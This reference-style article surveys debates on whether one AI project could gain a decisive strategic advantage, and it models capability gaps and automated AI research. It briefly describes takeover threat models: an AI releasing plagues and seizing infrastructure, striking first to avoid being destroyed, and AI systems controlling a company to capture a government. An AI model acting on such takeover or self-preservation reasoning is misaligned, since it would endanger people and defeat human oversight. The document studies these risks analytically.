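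The evidence on human knowledge is also mixed. Like language models, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II needed human examples to get started. This fits Hanson's claim that AI would have to inherit what humanity had already worked out. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a small group of programmers, and later a huge pool of electronic data, would be enough to teach an AI. A company that trains on public text can use the work of millions of people without sharing anything in return. Its rivals can train on most of the same text, though, so the text alone won't put any one company ahead.

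## The view that slow progress can still give a decisive lead

Even if progress is gradual and many projects share in it, as Christiano expects, one of them might still become able to overpower the others. Sotala argued for this possibility by asking how capable an AI would have to be, and Kokotajlo by asking how long a lead its developers would need.

### An edge in one field

Sotala wrote in 2016 that a hard takeoff, meaning a rapid rise to superhuman intelligence, would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage but not necessary. An AI vastly better than people at everything could win in many ways. A less capable AI would need only one kind of attack that human defences can't stop, plus the means to carry on afterwards.

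*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* describes, as its main example, an AI that masters biological attack and is moderately good at logistics and production. The AI releases plagues that devastate human society, then uses drone factories it has bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities. *Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests that a small edge might be enough because attack can be easier than defence. Containing a single plague can cost millions of dollars, and each new variant may force defenders to develop and distribute another vaccine.

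How capable the AI would have to be also depends on its aims and circumstances. If it runs on electricity from power plants that people operate, it would have to be able to run its own before it could destroy civilization and survive. An AI that values the people now alive would have to find a less destructive method, which might take more skill. But an AI that expects people to destroy it might attack before it is sure it can rebuild.

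Sotala argues that a takeover becomes possible at a lower level of ability, but rivals can also reach that level more easily. If the second project is a month behind the first, it may have an AI that can design vaccines by the time the first is ready to attack. The length of the lead therefore still matters, because the leader has to keep its edge long enough to use it.

### Thirty years of industrial progress

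Kokotajlo had heard Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He accepted this for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo began with chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds between them. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He imagined rating countries in the same way by their ability to make war. He guessed that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which corresponds to roughly a 15% chance of winning. He put the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and thought it would also have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 if the whole country could have travelled back in time.

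He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could keep shooting down planes thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. Small, advanced countries had also beaten huge empires. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way. None of them got thirty years ahead of the others, so they kept one another in check.

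Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian, and one reader drew a different lesson from the warships. The reader argued that a better design gave little advantage by itself, because every country with enough shipyards switched to the new type and the arms race started again. If that is right, a lead in ideas matters less than a lead in the capacity to build things.

If progress runs ten times faster than in the industrial era, a three-year lead covers as much progress as a thirty-year lead did then. If it runs a hundred times faster, a lead of a little under four months is enough. Leads this short are much easier to imagine than a lead of thirty years. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

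In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on, backed by huge investments or government funding. The frontrunner starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. Kokotajlo compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But with progress 10 to 100 times faster, they would correspond to only 5 to 50 years, and would reach the thirty-year mark only if progress were at least sixty times faster.

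### Must the leader out-invent everyone else?

Kokotajlo often heard a version of Christiano's point about small groups. It held that to take over the world, one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, even though they would be going through the same takeoff.

He answered with a simple model. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. It can use all public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has hoarded another 100, and ten rivals have each hoarded 50, with no overlap between hoards. Together the rivals know 1,500 ideas, and they may be finding new ones several times as fast as the leader. But the leader can use 1,100 ideas, while each rival can use only 1,050. If having more ideas makes a project faster at finding others, the leader will also pull further ahead of each rival.

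A leader can stay ahead without matching the combined output of the world, as long as it can keep its innovations to itself. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little during takeoff, because people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but did not have a bomb until four years after the United States. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought a single AI project could keep its secrets much more easily than a national economy could.

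Hoarding also costs money, since a company can't sell what it keeps secret. Kokotajlo thought a project might run for about five years on funds from investors, a parent company or a government, and pointed out that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Christiano replied that companies sell access to their technology because the income pays for more research, so a project that refused to sell would fall behind. The problem gets worse in a booming economy, because a backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be poor two years later compared with investors whose companies had been selling all along.

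Kokotajlo partly accepted this. He suggested that a government could tax the growing economy to fund a secret project. Another reader suggested that companies could sell access to their AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Either would let a project hoard for longer, although a project funded by a whole country's taxes would hardly be a small group.

### Coalitions, size and trade

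The model also gives a reason why rivals might want to join forces. If the ten rivals pooled their hoards, they would have 1,500 ideas to the leader's 1,100, and they could stop publishing so that the leader gained no more ideas from them. Kokotajlo replied that such a coalition would be hard to form, partly because he thought AI research depended on rare, talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive strategic advantage.

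In the discussion that followed, he argued that a coalition covering much of the world would leak, and that a coalition that could keep secrets would have to put a few people in charge. He expected projects to form two or three alliances of almost equal strength. But that outcome counts against his conclusion, because near-equal alliances could check one another as the great powers had.

Another reader objected that thirty years is the lead a large country would need. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller fraction of the region's income and population, and ruled the region three years later. The reader granted that income is a poor measure of power, but doubted that AI companies had a larger share of the world's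 military strength than of its income.

A commenter also challenged the comparison with Germany, pointing out that the Germany of 1939 depended on imports, including goods from the Soviet Union, that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. Its tanks would have crossed Europe only until they ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have seized western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed. The commenter answered that Germany had begun the war without the necessary reserves of fuel and munitions, and that European industry in 1910 could not have made enough of either. Kokotajlo replied, "Maybe you are right," and called himself an armchair general.

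This objection applies even more strongly to an AI company. The company might have software that the rest of the world would need thirty years to develop at the old pace, but it would still depend on chips, power grids and machine tools that are not thirty years ahead.

### Two cars on a ramp

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument for a reason that none of these readers had given. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* begins with an improved version of the argument. In that version, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is probably decisive if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era. Leads of that length are reasonably common today, and a project has a reasonable chance of keeping one for a few years. In this last step, he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead in time.

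Suppose the leader has 120 ideas that its nearest rival lacks. If the rival gains 10 ideas a month, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level. If progress then speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 100 a month, it needs only 1.2 months. The leader still has the same 120 extra ideas, but its lead in time has shrunk by 90%. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,200.

Kokotajlo compared two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, the leading project's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

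He then supposed that only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and 90% are public. Suppose that after the speed-up, both projects pick up 90 public ideas a month, while the leader finds another 10 and the rival another 8. After a year, the leader's advantage has grown from 120 ideas to 144. But the rival now gains 98 ideas a month, so it could reach the leader's current position in about a month and a half. Before the speed-up, that would have taken it twelve months.

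This removes the benefit that Kokotajlo had expected from faster progress. If the acceleration comes mostly from shared progress, a project three years ahead at the old pace would be only about 0.3 years ahead when everything moved ten times faster, so its advantage would be no greater than before. It would have a decisive lead if it stayed three years ahead throughout the takeoff, but Kokotajlo wrote that this would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

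A reader thought Kokotajlo was being too hard on himself, since a slow takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said his main argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely improvement is spread, the harder the speed-up itself makes it for anyone to keep a long lead.

### What survives the retraction

Kokotajlo still held that a shorter lead is enough when progress is fast, though he called his model "a bit janky" and said he would like to see data showing that the necessary lead had shrunk as the world produced more ideas per year. He also still held that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common, but his evidence for this was thin. In a post whose title begins *how common is it for one entity to have a 3 year*, he had asked readers for examples of companies or research projects about three or more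 years ahead of their competitors, and said that solid statistics would be best.

He also found that he and Christiano were closer on one point than he had thought. Christiano had written that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. Christiano's doubts were about companies, because he argued that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of world spending, and so would look more like a coalition of states.

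Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the United States if it could take over the government from within, through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks with the help of advanced technology. He usually imagined that AI systems the company had built or bought would control the company by then. This approach would avoid the problem of the company being smaller than the United States, but it depends on how persuasive AI can be and how well governments can resist it, and a long research lead doesn't determine either.

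The retraction also has less force if one project does a large share of the research. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. That might be true if, of every 100 new ideas, the leader finds and hoards 30, its nearest rival finds and hoards 10, and everyone else publishes 60. The leader then gains 90 ideas in the time the rival gains 70. By this rough calculation, if they start level and the pace stays steady, after a year the rival will need nearly three and a half more months to reach the leader's current position.

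That is close to the 0.3-year lead that Kokotajlo considered enough if progress is a hundred times faster than in the industrial era. If progress is only ten times faster, the leader needs a three-year lead and would take more than ten years to build it. So a 30% share might be enough in a very fast takeoff, but in a slower one the leader would also need its hoard to speed up its own research considerably.

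Kokotajlo also accepted a reader's suggestion that leaks and spying might speed up less than technology does, which would let a project hoard more before anything got out. He wasn't sure this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads, but he thought it "probably" made a decisive strategic advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations.

All of this treats technology as a single quantity. Another reader of the retraction distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a tall one in a single important capability. Sotala had the second in mind, and a project may not need a long general lead to gain it. In an example from the earlier discussion, an AI with no special general intelligence is so good at choosing nuclear targets that it adds 1,000 points to a country's rating in nuclear war, giving the country more than a 99% chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent.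 Many companies might be able to write such a program, but only a state with a large arsenal could use it. The commenter who proposed the example doubted that any state would risk a first strike.

### Leads of months

By 2025, Kokotajlo was again arguing that a short lead could be decisive. He and the researcher Tom Davidson discussed whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Kokotajlo said that if nobody attacked or blockaded it, even a small country probably could by entering an intelligence explosion years before anyone else, and perhaps by entering one only months before. If progress ran at a hundred times the normal speed, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. He thought a lead of twenty to forty years in military technology had been enough over the past century for a small country to beat a large one.

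Davidson asked why copying would not speed up as well, since an engineer who copies a product starts with more clues than the one who invented it. Kokotajlo answered that people would still take months or years to work out how a product was made, and that the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. A rival with its own AI would work this out faster. But in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo had published that year with several co-authors, a project six months behind still lacks AI that can match the best human researchers when the leader's algorithms are improving at a hundred times the normal rate.

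A project that is ahead could still lose its lead to a rival with much more computing power. Kokotajlo began one example with Israel six months ahead and holding 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped the example because he thought the United States would catch up quickly.

Kokotajlo's later view is compatible with the retraction if each project's acceleration comes mainly from its own AI. The follower then goes through the same acceleration six months later and stays six months behind. If the leader sells its AI to rivals or publishes its methods, those rivals speed up too, and the lead shrinks. His confidence in short leads therefore depends on improvement being much more local than in the future he took from Christiano in 2019.

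A rival could also catch up by theft. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that China was quite likely to steal the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of a leading American model. Security staff at AI companies had told him that China had probably penetrated their systems already and could take what it really wanted. This is in tension with his earlier hope that a project could go years without a serious leak. He expected spying to become much harder once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who know the secrets, so the best time to steal a model might be before progress is at its fastest. If the leader were advancing at a hundred times the normal speed, a thief who needed a month to put a stolen model to work would already be about eight years of ordinary progress behind.

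## How a lead in time becomes a gap in capability

Kokotajlo measures a lead in years of ordinary progress, which doesn't show how much better the leader's systems are. That depends on how capability grows. In the simplest case, the follower traces the leader's path exactly, after a fixed delay of L months. If L is four and the leader reaches some level in March, the follower reaches it in July. The figures below for this case are this reference's own calculations, and they illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast outcomes.

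Capability also needs a unit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) counts AI software as having doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. A gain in ability or thinking speed also counts as a doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. If both projects have the same chips, a leader whose software is 16 times better on this measure has the equivalent of 16 AI researchers for each one its rival has.

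### Steady growth

Suppose capability doubles every d months. The leader has then made L/d doublings that the follower has yet to make, so the ratio between them is:

leader ÷ follower = 2^(L/d)

If the follower is four months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubles every month instead, the same delay covers four doublings, and the leader is 16 times as capable. A delay of 16 months with a doubling every four months also covers four doublings, so the leader is again 16 times as capable.

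Secrecy and speed can therefore substitute for each other. A project that keeps a rival 16 months behind gains the same advantage as one that keeps it four months behind but improves four times as fast. But if faster progress shortens the delay in the same proportion, the gap does not grow. When the delay and the doubling time both fall from four months to one, the leader is still one doubling ahead. This is roughly what happens when a speed-up comes mostly from shared ideas, the case that led Kokotajlo to withdraw his argument.

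*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI can do most AI research, the leader's gap can only grow, and at an accelerating pace. Steady exponential growth, however fast, doesn't increase the ratio between the leader's capability and a rival's if the delay between them is fixed. If capability doubles every month and the rival remains four months behind, the leader stays 16 times as capable.

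The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises when growth accelerates. Suppose two projects are four months apart and both double their capability every four months, and the leader then speeds up to a doubling every month. The follower speeds up in the same way four months later. Meanwhile, the ratio rises from 2 to 3.4 after one month, 5.7 after two, 9.5 after three and 16 after four. It then stays at 16 until the leader accelerates again.

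### Growth that keeps accelerating

In some models, acceleration never stops. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability, then dA/dt = kA², where A is capability and k is a constant. Doubling A makes progress four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes half as long as the last. If one doubling takes six months, the next takes three and the one after that takes one and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into a year.

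The resulting curve is a hyperbola, with capability growing without limit as a particular date approaches. Capability at any moment is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. If the leader has s months left and the follower is L months behind, the follower has s + L months left, so the leader is (s + L)/s times as capable.

| Growth | Delay (L) | Pace or position of the leader | Leader ÷ follower |
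|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 months | Doubles every 4 months | 2 |
| Exponential | 4 months | Doubles every month | 16 |
| Exponential | 16 months | Doubles every 4 months | 16 |
| Exponential | 1 month | Doubles every month | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | 4 months | 12 months before the asymptote | 1.33 |
| Hyperbolic | 4 months | 1 month before | 5 |
| Hyperbolic | 4 months | 0.1 months before | 41 |

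In the hyperbolic case, the gap widens mostly at the very end. A year before the asymptote, the leader is only a third more capable than the follower, a smaller advantage than it would have if both were doubling every four months. Eleven months later it is five times as capable, and less than four weeks after that it is 41 times as capable. A small early gap is therefore weak evidence that the gap will stay small when growth is accelerating.

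Copying still narrows the gap. If leaks cut the delay from four months to one, the ratio a month before the asymptote would be 2 instead of 5. With a tenth of a month left, it would be 11 instead of 41.

### Explosive growth without an asymptote

A hyperbola can describe much of a real process and then stop fitting before the asymptote, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of a population that later levels off. But Ord shows that even the mathematics of explosive growth doesn't have to include an asymptote. He starts from the equation that economists commonly use:

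dA/dt = kA^p

(Ord calls the exponent r, which other researchers use for the returns to software research.) If p is 1, growth is exponential, as with Yudkowsky's reinvested bond. If p is even slightly above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote.

The exponent can come from a standard economic model of research, in which

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here E is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work, and β is positive because later ideas are harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour equals computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency of the software. If computing power also stays constant, p is 1 + λ − β. An asymptote then appears whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

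Ord then replaces kA^p with a general function, f(A). Adding up the time that each small improvement takes gives the total time needed to rise from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is always positive, there is an asymptote if and only if this total is finite. Growth can outpace every exponential in either case, since that only requires f(A)/A to rise without limit.

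If f(A) = A log A, capability grows as a double exponential, which outpaces every ordinary exponential but stays finite on every date. Each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit. If each doubling instead took half as long as the last, the times would sum to a finite total and capability would reach an asymptote. Ord suggests that A log A growth could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. He considers this a narrow possibility as long as the model treats improvement as continuous.

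Real improvement comes in steps, however, because each advance takes a generation time to feed into the next. In a stepped model, each generation adds f(A) to the current capability, A. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version of this model, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. In the stepped version, if every step takes the same time, capability is finite at any date because only a finite number of steps have occurred and each adds a finite amount.

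This is enough to produce an enormous gap. Suppose each step takes three months and the follower is always one step behind. The leader is twice as capable as the follower after three months, 3 times after six, 7 times after nine, 43 times after a year and 1,807 times after fifteen months.

Progress reaches an asymptote only if the time each step takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Ord illustrates this with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. If the doubling times instead shrank in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit and there would be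 no asymptote.

Ord proves that a stepped process has an asymptote exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little. Gains that shrink as 1/n, where n is the step number, are enough if the generation times shrink slightly faster than 1/n. But if the generation times shrink only as 1/n, even multiplying capability by 2^A at every step produces no asymptote.

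Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI may need only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that organizes its work, but a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* also ranks the loops by delay, with software improvement the shortest and chip production, which needs new factories, the longest.

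Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

A fixed delay also removes the asymptote from a continuous model. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that better AI adds to research only after developers have spent some time deploying it. With their illustrative values, capability becomes infinite after about 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay it stays finite, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still much faster than exponential growth. Their proof does not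 cover systems in which some improvements feed back immediately.

A capability gap can widen enormously without an asymptote or instant improvement. It widens if progress accelerates and the doubling time shrinks by a larger proportion than the follower's delay does.

### A temporary window

Growth must eventually slow. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. A follower on the same path reaches the same ceiling L months after the leader, which closes the gap.

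How quickly the gap closes after the leader reaches the ceiling depends on how the projects were growing. If both double every month until they hit the ceiling, and the follower is four months behind, the leader is 16 times as capable when it stops, and that ratio falls to 8, 4, 2 and 1 over the next four months. With hyperbolic growth and the same lag, the gap stays large for longer. If the leader hits the ceiling a tenth of a month before its asymptote, it is 41 times as capable as the follower at that moment, 31 times after one month, 21 after two and 11 after three, and the follower catches up during the fourth.

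Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. AI progress would start as exponential growth at a human pace, then accelerate as automation shortened the generation time. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, then finally level off. If two projects were separated by a fixed delay, the ratio of their capabilities would be steady at first, then rise, hold steady at the higher level, and fall back toward one.

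The gap might begin to close long before the ceiling. Forethought assumes that the returns to software research fall by the same amount with every doubling of software and reach zero at the ceiling. If returns start at 1.2, its median value, progress stops accelerating after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. The ratio between leader and follower would start to shrink within L months of that point.

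All of this assumes that the follower can keep moving along the leader's path after the leader stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines a follower whose progress depends partly on the leader. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead). With a fixed delay, the two are equal.

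In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops. A follower that borrows heavily can keep up with a moving leader yet take a long time to overtake one that has stopped.

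In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it does more of the work itself and its own research keeps accelerating. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario, so the example shows only how much lag and catch-up time could differ.

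The gap might also never close. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-amplifying growth that ends as further progress becomes harder. Even a brief episode of such growth can leave a lasting lead in capability, because the system keeps what it has gained when growth slows. A follower that has a weaker episode, or none, might not reach the same level. Ord also notes that an explosion might stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it. Two projects with different designs could then have different ceilings, and the follower's might be higher.

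### What a single number leaves out

Ratios such as 16 or 41 depend on the scale. Ord explains that the Elo ratings Kokotajlo borrowed from chess are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress can look linear in Elo and exponential in strength. If researchers recorded AI capability as a number of doublings, a leader 16 times ahead would be four points ahead. Taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't change whether the curve has an asymptote, but it can greatly change how large a gap appears.

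On some scales, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is meaningless. Gan uses an index that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts below 0, so only the difference between the two projects is meaningful. The leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and about 15 of those to reach 0.5. By Gan's equation for the leader, a rival that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by about 0.06 at the start and 0.71 at the end.

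A gap can also look large on one measure and small on another. Suppose one system fails once in 100 tasks and another once in 1,600. The second goes 16 times as long between failures, but their success rates are 99% and 99.94%. Ord raises this problem for the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack other abilities, such as learning continually or thinking creatively.

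Having more workers is different from having better ones. Sixteen copies of a competent researcher may get through sixteen times as many experiments and still miss an idea that one brilliant researcher would find. Ord points out that models based on software efficiency describe an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency and capability separately. In its model, a more capable AI can automate more kinds of research task, but the same computing power must then cover all of them, so gains in capability alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion. Two projects with the same overall score might therefore have quite different prospects.

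Researchers who represent AI by a single number generally acknowledge that this is a simplification. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* notes that Bostrom described his growth equations as "intended for illustration only". Forethought also represents AI by one abstract quantity, its ability to do AI research.

Research ability is a reasonable measure for studying how fast AI improves itself, but it is less informative about what a project could do to its rivals. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or cyber operations, long before it is superhuman in general. Two projects four months apart in AI research might be a year apart in finding software vulnerabilities and equally good at designing drones.

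## Whether automated AI research compounds, and at what cost

If one project trails another by a fixed amount of time, the ratio of their capabilities grows only while progress accelerates. Automated research keeps accelerating if the extra labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two effects with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, four researchers write the 4.5 after that in just over a month, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight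 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

Eth and Davidson define r, the returns to software research, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If researchers working in parallel never duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days when r is 3, and 41, 55 and 74 days when r is 0.7.

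A project can gain a large temporary advantage by automating AI research first, even if its research never becomes self-accelerating. Even the slower case would improve software about thirtyfold in under a year. If a rival followed the same path four months behind, the leader's software would be about seven times as good when the rival automated its own research, and about two and a half times as good six months later.

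### Estimating r

Comparing the growth of human research effort with the growth of software efficiency already gives some evidence about r. The best data come from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of research effort brought 1.4 doublings in training efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of programs that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

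These estimates are weak because nobody records research effort directly. Epoch AI estimated it from the number of researchers in the field, which leaves out changes in their average ability and ideas borrowed from other fields. Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at about 1 to 4, then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing.

In August 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more detailed estimate in the Forethought paper on how quick and big such an explosion would be. They started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it five times:

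| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models further after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new, larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as easy improvements run out | 1.2 |

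Each step involves judgement, and the result is close enough to 1 that a small change in one step matters. For example, the second row doubles r as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving everything else the same lowers the final estimate to about 1.0. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

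### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what happens after a company automates all its AI research. They assumed the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. This gives it 900 times as much research labour, but Davidson and Houlden expected software progress to speed up only about eightfold, with a range of 2 to 32.

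Davidson and Houlden estimated the speed-up using several rough methods. Five AI researchers gave answers equivalent to a tenfold speed-up when asked for the total, and 28-fold when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. They chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

Each simulation drew random values for this initial speed-up, r, the distance to the ceiling on software, and how much parallel work is wasted. In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year. In 18%, at least ten years did. Davidson and Houlden trust at most one significant figure, so they report the first result as about 60%. This is separate from the 60% chance that r is above 1.

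The initial speed-up accounts for most of this. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software, so a year with software progress at six times the old rate gives three years of total progress. The last column of the table shows the chance of reaching each mark if research sped up once, by an amount drawn from their range, and then neither accelerated nor slowed:

| Progress | Time | Forethought's simulations | Initial speed-up alone |
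|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs in which progress compounds roughly offset those in which it fades, so the headline result is little evidence of whether progress compounds. At the median values, compounding is weak. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, because doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by only 23%.

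Compounding makes a large difference over four months, because some of the simulations contain a short burst of very fast progress. For a rival four months behind, this result matters more than the one-year result, because the rival could miss the whole burst even if a year's progress looked the same with or without compounding.

### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A company with 900 times as much labour and the same chips would have far more ideas than it could test. The historical data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to that growth.

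Forethought offers several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and scaffolds.

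These are good reasons to think that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, but they don't show how fast. At the median values in the August simulations, labour and computing power have equal weight in research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a company spends efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is a third and nothing else changes, Forethought's r falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

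It also matters whether extra labour can keep making up for a shortage of computing power. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative cost of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Randomly assigning staff and computing power to research teams would give better evidence but would be very expensive.

Another difficulty is that many algorithmic improvements help large systems more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this formula:

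capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. But developers may have found so many improvements that depend on more computing power because their computing power was growing and they had little reason to look for others. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale, and nobody knows how many they would find.

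### Training runs and ceilings

Eth and Davidson think that long training runs would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing power.

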